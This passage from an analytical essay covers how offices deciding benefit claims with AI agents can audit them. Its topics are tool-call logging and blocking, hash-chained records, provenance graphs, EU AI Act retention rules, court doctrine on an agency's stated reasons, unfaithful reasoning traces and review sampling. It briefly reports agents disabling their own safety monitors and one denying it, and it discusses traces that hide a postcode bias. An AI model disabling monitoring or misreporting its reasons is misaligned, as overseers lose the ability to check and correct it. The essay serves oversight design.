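Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. In the first, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. They argue that a project with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure logging.

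The second result concerns delay and is more useful to an office. Their program Aegis stops each tool call before it takes effect, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It records each decision in a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a claimant or official would not notice the delay.

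With six tool calls per claim, the program would add about 50 milliseconds to each decision, or a little over eight minutes of computing time a day across all 10,000 claims. Checking its false alarms would take far longer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set but also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 720 of the office's 60,000 daily calls, and if an official needed five minutes to check each one, that would take 60 hours of work a day. The office could avoid this by having the program only record most calls and letting it block only a few risky ones, such as changes to bank details.

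The third result covers cases where the logs are missing. Each agent is set up to leave a faint statistical pattern in its choice of words, and an auditor with the right key can use the patterns to tell which agent wrote each part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, its attribution score fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method can't check whether agents followed the rules or repair an altered log, and an office would have to install the patterns before anything went wrong.

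Nian and colleagues got all three results from tools they developed themselves. They tested no commercial products, and they acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete audit of a working system. The figure for delay is probably the most reliable, since calculating a fingerprint and a signature takes very little computing. The perfect score against 48 chosen attacks is little evidence of how the program would perform against attackers who know how it works.

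### Tracing a refusal back to its sources

The cause of a bad decision may lie in another organisation's records from months before, which the office's own log doesn't cover. If a provenance record also links each input to its own sources, it forms a graph that an investigator can follow back to those earlier records.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web, has a general model for such graphs. The model, *PROV-DM* (2013), describes provenance in terms of things, activities and responsible parties. A thing might be a wage return or a letter. An activity uses some things and produces others. A responsible party is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or a thing. W3C calls such a party an "agent", but the term is much broader than "AI agent" and would include the cleaner's employer.

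Each thing in the graph must have some fixed features, so the rules in force in May and those in force in July are separate things. The graph links the refusal to one of them. The instructions given to an AI agent count as a plan, W3C's term for the steps a party intended to follow.

A slightly more complicated version of the claim shows why this helps. In this version, the claims agent asks a second AI agent, the records agent, for the cleaner's earnings. The figures come from a payroll supplier, where a third AI agent sorts employers' wage returns by month. From top to bottom, the table below traces the steps from the letter back to the employer.

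| Thing | Activity that produced it | What the activity used | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Drafting the letter | Refusal, letter template | Claims agent, for the office |
| Refusal | Deciding the claim | Six monthly totals, doctor's report, July rules, agent's instructions | Claims agent, for the office |
| Six monthly totals | Fetching the earnings | Supplier's wage table | Records agent, for the claims agent |
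| Supplier's wage table | Sorting wages by month | Employer's wage return | Sorting agent, for the supplier |
| Employer's wage return | Running the payroll | Employer's time sheets | Employer |

In this version, the employer marked $600 of the March payment as arrears from the previous year. The supplier's sorting agent had no column for arrears and added the whole payment to March, so the claims agent received only an unusually high figure. An investigator who started with the log of the refusal would find that the claims agent had used the data it received. She would have to follow the graph three steps further back to find where the arrears marking was lost.

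The supervisor also wanted to know how many other people with back pay had received the same letter that week, and she could find out by following the provenance record forwards. Starting from the sorting agent, the office can find every wage table the agent produced, every claim that used one of those tables, and every refusal that followed. It can then compare those claims with the original wage returns. This would be very difficult with the traces, since most probably don't mention back pay.

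In W3C's model, a party that delegates work keeps some responsibility for the result, so tracing a mistake to the supplier doesn't make the supplier solely responsible. The records agent acted for the claims agent, which acted for the office, and the office chose a supplier whose tables had no column for arrears. The graph shows who was involved and on whose behalf, but a court or a contract determines how much each owes the cleaner. Logs often leave out part of this chain. According to Nian and colleagues, systems that record tool calls tend to capture the immediate actor more reliably than whoever set it to work, and Aegis has the same weakness.

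The supplier may also refuse to open its records, which contain other people's wages and perhaps trade secrets. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier could instead publish a signed pointer, which identifies an entry in its private log and includes a few harmless details, such as the fingerprint of the wage return. If a tribunal later orders the supplier to produce the return, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint to confirm it is the same document. But if the supplier has deleted the return by then, the fingerprint shows only that some document once existed.

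### What an intact log leaves open

A hash chain shows that an entry hasn't changed since someone recorded its fingerprint, but the entry could have been wrong from the start. The log correctly records that the database returned $1,550 for March, but the figure is still misleading. An official who approves 400 refusals in an hour without reading them leaves 400 genuine approval entries. If two agents share a password, the log may name the wrong one, and the chain will preserve that mistake.

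An agent that can write or switch off its own log creates a worse problem, because the log, like the trace, then depends on the agent's honesty. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its own agents had disabled monitoring and that one had denied doing so, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The logging software should therefore run outside the agent's control and permissions.

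Events that never reached the log leave no gap in the chain. The office can look for them by comparing records from systems that don't depend on each other. If the mail server sent 3,120 refusal letters on 14 July and the claims log contains 3,112 refusals, the office has to explain the eight extra letters. This works only for events that at least two systems would normally record, which is a good reason for the database, the mail server and the agent's software to keep separate logs.

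Even a complete and truthful log records the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The agent opened the doctor's report at 10:41 and refused the claim at 10:44, but the report may have had no influence on the refusal. The provenance graph has the same limitation. In W3C's example, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a link between the doctor's report and the refusal shows that the agent had the report but doesn't prove that the agent took it into account.

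The absence of a link is stronger evidence than its presence, so a log is often better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. In W3C's model, a thing can't affect an activity before the activity has begun to use it. If the log is complete and the agent opened the report only after it entered the refusal, the report played no part in the decision. The timestamps could then disprove a letter from the office claiming that the agent had considered the medical evidence.

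### Running the decision again

To investigate the cause by repeating the decision, the office would need the same model, settings and instructions, the edition of the rules that applied on 14 July, and every result that the tools returned that day. If the office queries the payroll database again in October, the supplier may have corrected the March figure, and the new run would then use different facts. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, a log can hold fingerprints and redacted summaries and point to fuller records under stricter access controls. The office would need those fuller records for a second run, because a fingerprint can only be used to check whether a copy or a guess matches what the database returned.

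Even with all of this, the second run may turn out differently. A model usually picks each token partly at random, and one different token early in a long trace can lead to a different argument. The office can reduce this variation by storing the random numbers it used, but can't always eliminate it, because small rounding differences between machines can also change a token.

A hundred runs are more informative than one. If the agent refuses the cleaner's claim in 80 of them, the refusal was the likely result, but the office also learns that about one in five people with the same file would have received the allowance. That is a reason to have an official decide such cases. The runs show how the agent tends to treat this file, not what happened in the original run, so they are useful for finding faults in the system but much less useful for explaining the original decision.

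The office also needs the model itself. Companies retire their hosted models and customers can't keep a copy, so the log eventually refers to a version that nobody outside the company can run. An office with an open-weight model can store the model's files with its logs and check them against a fingerprint in the provenance record. It also has to preserve the software that runs the model, and in five years that may be harder than keeping the files.

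### How long the law requires an office to keep its logs

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require logs specifically from AI systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its release, and supervise it in use. The system's provider (Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

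The duties cover public benefits because the Act classes systems that decide who is eligible for essential public assistance as high-risk. The duties don't apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with different starting dates for its parts (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to the National Law Review. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Some systems already on the market may have longer under the grace period in Article 111(2).

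Article 12 sets out what the logs are for and leaves most of the fields to the provider. It doesn't require anyone to use a hash chain, store an outside copy of the fingerprints, or keep the reasoning trace. An office could therefore comply with a log that its own staff can edit, although a court might give such a log little weight.

The six-month minimum is short for a benefits case. In an invented timetable that is not especially slow, the cleaner appeals on the last day of her thirty days, and the office takes three months to review the claim and refuses again. She spends another month preparing an appeal to a tribunal, which hears the case eight months later, about thirteen months after the first refusal. An office that kept its logs for only six months would have deleted them while she was waiting for the hearing, and the tribunal would have the letter but no record of what the agent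 looked up.

An office that did this might still break the law, because six months is only the minimum and the period must also suit the system's purpose. A period that ends before the appeals do seems unsuitable for a system that decides benefit claims. But the Act leaves that judgment to the office initially, and storage costs and privacy are both reasons to choose a short period. Logs of benefit claims contain wages and medical details, and Nian and colleagues concede that thorough audit records can conflict with the European data protection principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need.

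The office can ease the conflict by keeping the personal data in a separate store and putting only their fingerprints in the chain. It can then delete the data after the last possible appeal without breaking the chain. It should add a long random number to each item before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, anyone with the log could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible wage until one matched.

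The office could also keep most logs for six months and set aside the file of anyone who appeals. This would preserve the cleaner's log, but not the logs of other people with back pay who never appealed. If the tribunal found the fault in the supplier's wage tables thirteen months later, the office would no longer have the logs it needed to identify those people.

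## Whether generated reasoning can count as an institution's reasons

Suppose the invented office has kept everything, and the tribunal hearing the cleaner's appeal has the letter, the trace and the log. The tribunal still has to decide which of them contains the office's reasons for refusing her.

### Causes and justifications

A reason for a decision can be what caused it. It can also be a justification, which is a ground that the institution offers for the decision and will stand by. The two are the same when an examiner refuses a claim because the claimant earns too much and writes that down. They differ when she refuses it because she dislikes the claimant, but searches the file for a flaw and cites a real one.

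The faithfulness experiments test whether a trace accurately describes what caused the model's output. People can check a justification without knowing what happened inside the network. The cleaner's letter gives her average earnings as the reason for the refusal, so a tribunal can recalculate the average, look up the rule on late wages and find that the reason does not support the refusal.

A justification also commits the office in later cases. If the office refuses one claimant because her employer's letter is handwritten, it must treat the next handwritten letter the same way or explain the difference. In the postcode test, the agent accepted such a letter under the wealthy postcode and rejected it under the poor one. The office can't defend both decisions, whatever caused them.

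The causes of a decision still matter, because the law forbids some of them. They also matter to a claimant who wants to apply again. Replacing the handwritten letter with a typed one will not help her if the letter had nothing to do with the refusal.

Only the office can stand by a justification that a model writes, because the office pays the allowance and answers to the tribunal. It plainly stands by the letter, which it sends in its own name. But nobody at the office read the 8,000-word trace, which includes ideas that the model later dropped, among them the one that would have won the cleaner her claim. If the office adopted every sentence of the trace, it would be committed to contradictory arguments. It makes more sense to treat the letter as the office's justification and the trace as evidence of whether that justification was the real one.

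### The grounds an agency gave when it acted

American courts judge a federal agency's decision by the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, was considering their plans to reorganise it. The Commission approved a plan that let other preferred shareholders convert their shares into shares of the new company but required the managers to surrender theirs at cost plus 4% interest. It found no fraud, and said it was applying principles that courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

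The justices found no such ban in those principles. In court, the Commission also defended its order by citing its long experience with reorganisations and the managers' power over the process. The Supreme Court accepted that the Commission might have made findings on that basis to justify the order, but it had not made them. The Court held that an agency's action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", so it sent the case back to the Commission.

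This rule is stricter than the ones courts apply to other institutions. In *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, Stack (2007) points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. Agencies are different because Congress gave certain judgments to them alone. A court that upheld an agency's order on a ground the agency never considered would be making the agency's decision for it.

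This rule excludes the explanation that the office generated after the cleaner's phone call. Its finding that there was no evidence of back pay appears in neither the letter nor the trace, so a court applying *Chenery* could not uphold the refusal on that basis. The rule matters more once models write the explanations, because a model can write twenty new defences of a bad decision in a few minutes, much faster than a lawyer could, and the office can pick the best.

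The trace looks much stronger because the agent wrote it before the refusal. If a copy of its fingerprint is held outside the office, the office can also prove that nobody has changed the trace since.

Winning under this rule may not change the result. Justice Black complained in dissent that the majority was sending the case back so that the Commission could revise the language of its opinion. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*, the Commission took no new evidence and reaffirmed its order in February 1945. The dispute returned to the Supreme Court in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, and this time the Commission won. The cleaner might also receive a second refusal with better reasons. But somebody would first have to make a finding about when she earned the March wages, and her employer's note would then be hard to ignore.

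### Whether an unfaithful trace would pass

Under *Chenery*, a court judges a decision by the grounds in the record. The court doesn't have to establish that those grounds motivated the decision-maker. A trace that cites a sound rule but omits the influence of a postcode could therefore pass review, as could a letter that cites the same rule.

In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to restore a citizenship question to the census, explaining that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the record showed that he had taken steps to restore the question a week into his tenure with no concern for that Act, and that his staff had first tried to get other agencies to request the data. The Supreme Court sent the decision back. It held that agencies must offer "genuine justifications"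 and that accepting contrived ones would defeat the purpose of requiring reasons (quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*).

The opinion, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), contrasts this with the typical case, in which an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons. In the census case, the only stated reason seemed contrived. Traces that omit an influence differ in a similar way from traces that give an invented reason. If the agent refused a claim because of high earnings and was also swayed by something it didn't mention, the refusal looks like the typical case, unless the law forbids the unmentioned factor. If the only reason given in the letter played no part in the decision, the refusal looks more like the census case.

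A claimant would still find this hard to use. The justices stressed that they rarely review a record as extensive as the one that exposed the Secretary, and the claimant has only one file. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a paired test like the one on postcodes. An office can run such a test far more easily than anyone can reconstruct a minister's motives, but the result wouldn't settle the claimant's own case.

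It is also unclear whether a reason counts as contrived if nobody made it up deliberately. Ross's staff went looking for a justification, whereas the benefits office only sent out what its agent wrote. A court might decide that an unintended mismatch between stated and real reasons is not pretext. But the justices said the rule exists so that courts and the public can scrutinise an agency's real grounds, and an accidental mismatch prevents that just as much. The office's position would be much worse if it kept sending the same letters after seeing the results of its postcode test, because people there would then know that some of the reasons were false.

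The census ruling divided the court. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports Justice Thomas's objection that the court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. He expected opponents of future policies to use the new approach fully. His worry applies more strongly to an office that refuses thousands of claims a day, since every claimant could cite research on unfaithful reasoning traces. Courts would probably want evidence about the particular system before they questioned whether its stated reasons were the real ones.

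### The objection that people do the same

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. People in these studies were sometimes unaware of something that had strongly influenced their response, or knew of it but not of its effect. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain themselves by judging which causes would be plausible, so their explanations are accurate only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

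An examiner swayed by a claimant's district would then behave much like the agent. Nobody regards a postcode as a plausible ground for refusing a disability allowance, so she would cite the handwritten letter as her reason and believe that it was. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues concluded that automated decisions may be held to an unrealistic standard of transparency, because people overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

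The psychology of introspection is not fully settled. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, cites the dispute between Nisbett and Wilson and their critics Ericsson and Simon to show how polarised views of introspection are. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, since it is perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme continued its work. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say when thinking aloud during a task more than the explanations they give afterwards. If models are similar, that is another reason to prefer a reasoning trace to a later explanation.

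Defenders of a stricter standard for AI can concede most of this and still argue that a human examiner is accountable for her record in ways a model is not. A tribunal can question her. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, her answers may be poor evidence of what caused her decision, but she is bound by them. She has to explain why she accepted a similar letter last week, and she may face discipline if she lied or never opened the file. A model questioned about the same refusal generates a new explanation at no risk to itself, and that explanation does not bind its next run. The people who chose and supervise the model can be questioned and disciplined, provided the office has recorded who they are.

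Human errors are also less uniform. Suppose the invented office employed 500 examiners who each decided 20 claims a day, and 2% of claims involved late wages. One examiner who misunderstood the rule would get about two claims a week wrong, while an agent that decided every claim with the same misunderstanding would get 200 a day wrong. Appeals against that examiner's decisions would also stand out, because her colleagues would decide the same kind of claim correctly. If one model decided every claim, the same error would appear in all the late-wage files, so none of them would look unusual.

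No office has ever known the true causes of its staff's decisions, so it is a double standard to forbid AI decisions until traces reveal theirs. A trace may still deserve less trust than an examiner's notes, because much of the trust in those notes comes from the fact that examiners work among colleagues and can be questioned and disciplined. An office that replaces its examiners with AI has to find substitutes for these checks.

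### Reviewing the system instead of the decision

Caputo looks for those substitutes in the testing of the whole system. He proposes a new kind of record, a rule about updates and a new standard of review. He rejects the obvious reform of requiring agencies to explain each AI decision in terms a judge can follow, because it would invite explanations written after the fact. A court would learn only that the agency can give a plausible account of the output.

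An agency would have to add a Model and System Dossier to the ordinary administrative record whenever it adopted an AI system that it relied on to make rules or decide cases. The table lists the dossier's parts, with invented entries for the benefits office.

| Part of the dossier | What the invented office might enter |
|---|---|
| Identity and role | The agent refuses claims by itself, and no official reads most of the letters |
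| Data | The supplier's wage tables have no column for arrears |
| Performance | Error rates on old claims, in total and for each district |
| Stress tests | How the agent handles forged payslips |
| Monitoring | How far the refusal rate may move before a review starts |
| Available explanations | Letters and traces, with their known weaknesses |
| Change log | The new instructions of 2 June and the reason for them |
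| Responsibility | The head of claims, who can authorise changes |
| Supplier's terms | What the office may inspect, and what is a trade secret |

The dossier should be longer for systems that decide more serious matters. Systems need monitoring because they can get worse without changing. In Caputo's example, a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic may handle long COVID badly. Claimants could go to court over a gap in the dossier, for instance if the office knew of a weakness and did nothing about it.

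The rule about updates, which he calls the material-model-change trigger, is meant to stop an agency from changing its policy by changing its software. An update would count as material if it significantly affected outcomes, the factors behind them, or some groups more than others. A change in the model's basic design might count too. After a material update, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. This is less than the full public consultation American agencies must hold on many new rules.

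Choosing what to measure would be difficult. Suppose the invented office tests a new version on 2,000 old claims and treats a change of two percentage points in the refusal rate as material. The old version refuses 600 of the claims and the new one 612, a rise of 0.6 points. But among the 100 claims with late wages, refusals rise from 20 to 60, while among the other 1,900 they fall from 580 to 552. The office has in effect stopped applying its rule on late wages, and it would notice only if it counted those claims separately. Caputo suggests detecting changes in the factors behind decisions by comparing the network's internal activity on a fixed set of cases before and after an update. Until interpretability improves, paired tests are probably a better guide.

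He calls the new standard of review "deference to audit". American courts have often deferred to an agency's expertise. Under his proposal, they would instead check that the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the standards. If it had, they would presume the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. Auditors inside the agency would do part of this work, and outsiders such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would check it. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed, but not by arguing in general that AI is untrustworthy.

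This has advantages for the cleaner. Her lawyer would learn from the dossier that the wage tables omit arrears and that the instructions changed on 2 June, neither of which appears in her own file. She could use other people's refusals as evidence, and a victory could correct every similar claim. If a supplier claimed trade secrecy, the court could let her expert read the documents in confidence.

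Her losses come from the presumption. Suppose an audit finds that the agent decides 97% of claims correctly. That may well be better than the examiners it replaced, but it still leaves 300 wrong decisions a day. Even if the system is found to be reasonable, she doesn't know whether her decision is one of the 300. To win, she would have to find a specific flaw in a technical document, probably with an expert she can't afford. Winning might not help her quickly either. Caputo warns that cancelling every decision of a flawed system could leave millions of people in limbo, so he would often have courts order a repair and leave existing decisions in force. He accepts that courts may have to cancel those decisions if the system has systematically refused eligible people.

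How much she loses depends on which parts of a decision count as technical. If when she earned her wages is an ordinary question of fact, the audit is irrelevant to it and she can prove her case with her employer's note. If a court treats the agent's reading of the payroll data as part of the audited system, she starts at a disadvantage. The first interpretation fits the proposal better, because the dossier only supplements the ordinary record. Caputo also wants each claimant to receive an individual explanation that cites evidence in her file, and he recommends testing the factors in that explanation against the system's behaviour in similar cases. This would catch some invented reasons before they went into a letter.

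Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to obtain from the organisation that took a decision "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one used for public benefits, but systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can restrict the right, and Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. The article doesn't mention reasoning traces, and an office could try to satisfy it with an explanation written after the request.

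### Reasoning in checked steps

Another approach still focuses on the single decision but changes how the system produces it. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) proposes replacing one long trace with a series of separate steps. The nine types of step include retrieving evidence, classifying the case, checking it against rules, challenging the conclusion and deciding how much human review it needs. Each step must return its result in fixed fields. For example, the rule-checking step must list the rules it checked and any violations it found.

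Ordinary software can then check some of the reasoning without relying on the model to assess its own work. If five rules about earnings apply to the cleaner's claim and the step covers four, the software calculates 80% coverage before anyone sends a letter. The missing rule might be the one on late wages, and the software can catch the omission only if the office has put that rule on the list.

The last check assigns the case to one of four levels of review. At the lowest level, the decision takes effect immediately. At the next, a reviewer checks a sample of decisions. At the upper two, the system suspends the case, and a human must approve the decision before it takes effect.

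Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. The system could uphold the refusal, overturn all or part of it, or return it to the insurer because of a procedural fault. Two simpler systems received the same documents: ReAct, which answered in a single pass, and Plan-and-Solve, which wrote a plan and then carried it out. The paper reports 10 correct answers for the new design, 6 for ReAct and 5 for Plan-and-Solve, but its case-by-case table gives 9, 5 and 4.

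The paper puts more weight on whether mistakes reached a person. The new design sent both of its wrong answers for review. The simpler systems flagged none of theirs, but as described, they had no means of flagging a case. The new design also suspended 7 of the 11 cases, and a random choice of 7 would have included both mistakes 38% of the time (7/11 × 6/10). Seck chose the cases to expose the failures that the design is meant to prevent, and concedes that 11 cases in one field are too few for confidence in the accuracy figures.

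In one case, a patient had not tried enough medication to meet the insurer's criteria. Plan-and-Solve produced a long analysis that correctly found the criteria unmet, but then contradicted that finding by overturning the refusal.

In another case, only one of two proposed spinal operations met the criteria. The new design at first correctly approved only that one. Its challenge step then raised a bad objection, and a later step designed to reject such objections accepted it, so the system changed its decision to approve both. But the log preserved the original answer and the change, so a reviewer could see where the reasoning had gone wrong.

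Fixed steps make contradictions and gaps easier to find, but they don't ensure that the stated reasons are faithful. A language model still carries out each step, and what it enters in a field can depend on factors that the entry leaves out. In the postcode example, the rule-checking step could enter "insufficient evidence" for the handwritten letter under the poor postcode and "sufficient" under the wealthy one. Both entries would be in the right format. In Seck's design, later steps also receive the accumulated record of the case, so the final decision can draw on details that don't appear in any field.

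An office could narrow this route by showing the deciding step only the completed fields. The postcode could then affect the decision only through an earlier entry, and the office could withhold it from the steps that don't need it. Fields are also easier to test than prose. Seck measured answers and levels of review but reports no such test. The invented office could run one on the cleaner's claim by changing the entry for the $600 from "earned in March" to "earned last year", leaving everything else the same, and running the deciding step a hundred times. If the agent still refused her as often as before, her earnings, the only reason given in the letter, would not have been the reason for the refusal.

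## How much of the record people can review

The tribunal that hears the cleaner's appeal has one file to read, but the hypothetical office produces 10,000 files a day. Each contains about 8,000 words of the agents' reasoning, for a daily total of 80 million words. At an assumed 250 words a minute, with no pauses to check evidence such as payslips, one file takes 32 minutes to read and a day's files take 5,333 hours. The office would need 667 people reading for eight hours a day, which is more than the 500 examiners it would need to decide all 10,000 claims without AI, at 20 claims a day each.

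Traces of 800 words would reduce the number of readers needed from 667 to 67, but OpenAI's tests suggest that reviewers would also learn less from them. Either way, people will read only a small part of the record, and what they find will depend on how they choose that part.

### What a random sample finds

Suppose a fault affects a share p of all claims, and a reviewer picks n files at random. The chance that one file is free of the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that all n files are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore

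1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p), which for rare faults is close to 3/p.

| Share of claims affected | Claims affected each day | Files to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 149 | 79 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 159 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 2,995 | 1,597 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 29,956 | 15,977 hours |

The cleaner's problem belongs in the top row of the table. If 2% of claims involve late wages and the agent misreads the rule every time, ten people reading for a day would very probably find the mistake. One person would need about eight years to find a fault that harms one claimant a day.

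These figures assume that readers recognise the fault in every affected file they read. If they recognise it only half the time, they need to read twice as many files. In the cleaner's file, for example, the clue is half a sentence about March in the middle of a long discussion of her back. The formula also assumes that the fault lasts. If it affects only one claim, a reader has to read 9,500 of that day's 10,000 files to have a 95% chance of finding it.

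Sampling works much better for estimating how often the agents make wrong decisions. Suppose reviewers check 400 random files and find 12 wrong decisions, or 3%. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400), about 0.85 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 1.3% and 4.7%. Reading the files takes 213 hours. The precision depends on the number of files sampled and hardly at all on how many claims the office handles, so an office with ten times as many claims could learn as much from a sample of 400. Caputo's description of an agency as a system with measurable error rates relies on this property.

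### Faults that no single file reveals

A fault can affect everyone in a small group and still be hard to find by reading a random sample of files. Suppose a badly worded instruction makes the agent refuse anyone who has ever won an appeal, and three such people apply each day. Reviewers would need to read about 10,000 random files for a 95% chance of finding one of these refusals.

The postcode bias is much more common and still hard to find by reading. In the earlier example, it caused about 30 extra refusals a day among the 1,000 allowance claims from the poor district. A random sample of 400 files would contain about 40 from that district. If the office refuses roughly 30% of claims, the refusal rates for those 40 files and the other 360 will often differ by seven or eight percentage points by chance, so a three-point gap would not stand out. Closer reading wouldn't help, because each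 refusal comes with a plausible reason, such as a handwritten letter.

Some faults appear only when someone compares files. Suppose that over 90 days the agents approve 40 claims that all pay into the same bank account, and each file contains a proper application and doctor's report. A reviewer who read 30,000 of the 900,000 files from those months would have less than a 40% chance of drawing at least two of the 40. To notice the match, the reviewer would then have to remember an account number from thousands of files earlier.

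A computer can find the shared account in seconds by counting account numbers in the log. It can also compare refusal rates across all of a month's decisions instead of a few hundred. With 30,000 claims from the poor district and 270,000 from elsewhere, chance would move the difference by only about 0.3 points, so a gap of three points would be obvious. The office would still need its paired test to find out whether the postcode caused the gap or people in that district had weaker claims. Counting finds only the patterns that somebody thought to look for, and it requires records in fixed fields, which is one reason *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* calls for structured records that auditors can query.

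The same knowledge can improve a sample. An office that already worries about late wages can pull 100 of those claims instead of reading random files, of which only two in every 100 involve late wages. This doesn't help the office find faults it hasn't thought of, so it also needs to read some files at random.

### Waiting for complaints

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for the United States Congress to oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. With a "fire alarm", it sets up procedures for affected people and groups to complain, and then investigates their complaints. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, and that observers had mistaken this preference for neglect.

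Complaints take the office little work because claimants look for the mistakes themselves. Claimants also know things that aren't in the file. The cleaner knew at once that the March payment was late wages, which no reader of the trace could be sure of. Because one model decides every claim, her complaint could also lead the office to thousands of similar mistakes if somebody follows it up.

The European Union's Digital Services Act shows how many errors an appeals system can catch. The act covers online platforms, which delete or restrict enormous numbers of posts and product listings. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, people submitted 165 million appeals through the platforms' own procedures in two years, and 30% of them, about 50 million, led to a reversal. That is far more than any team of inspectors could have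 found. The 30% isn't an error rate for all decisions, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

Some people affected by a wrong decision never complain. A claimant who receives an allowance by mistake has no reason to, so an office that relied on complaints would learn only about wrong refusals, and might gradually make its agents too generous. Someone whose postcode led to a refusal gets a letter about insufficient evidence and can't know that the same evidence was enough for somebody else. Others are too ill to appeal, don't have the time, or assume that the computer must be right.

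Some people harmed by faulty records do not complain, as happened at the British Post Office. Its branch accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, showed losses that the subpostmasters who ran the branches had not caused. Courts convicted many of them based on its data. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, Southwark Crown Court overturned the first six of these convictions, and the Court of Appeal overturned 39 more four months later. Many subpostmasters had covered shortfalls with their own money, and a count of formal complaints would have missed those who did so without protest.

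### The limit on audit data in the Horizon case

Horizon also shows what can happen when someone does complain but few people can open the record that holds the evidence. Fujitsu's contract required from the start an audit trail of all transactions and events that nobody could alter or delete, according to *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023), a company director's statement to the public inquiry into the affair. The Post Office had to send Fujitsu an audit record query to see the archived data.

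Fujitsu's contract with the Post Office limited these queries. The Post Office's *Audit Record Requests (Increase In Limits)* (2008) records the terms of January 2003, which obliged Fujitsu to answer up to 330 queries in any twelve months and up to 46 in a calendar month. Each query covered one branch for up to 31 days. Fujitsu would also analyse help-desk calls and fault logs to check the integrity of the data, and let its staff write witness statements, for up to 150 queries a year. In 2004 the Post Office raised the yearly total to 720, at a recurring cost of about £160,000, because the old limits did not meet the needs of its security team and clients.

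The contract price covered 720 queries, and the Post Office could pay for more. Burges Salmon and Fieldfisher's *Process of making ARQ request to Fujitsu* (2024), a letter from the Post Office's lawyers to the inquiry, gives a price of £225 for each further query and a usual wait of two to six weeks. It also says that the Post Office typically exceeded the 720. In a transcript from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), a Fujitsu witness also gives 720 as the number of queries, and 250 as the number for litigation.

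According to an internal email from 2004, the enlarged allowance was 720 queries or 15,000 days of branch data, whichever came first. The network's roughly 12,000 branches produced more than four million branch-days a year, so the allowance covered about 0.3% of the record. That would have been plenty to estimate how often Horizon went wrong, if someone had chosen the branches at random and compared the data with independent evidence.

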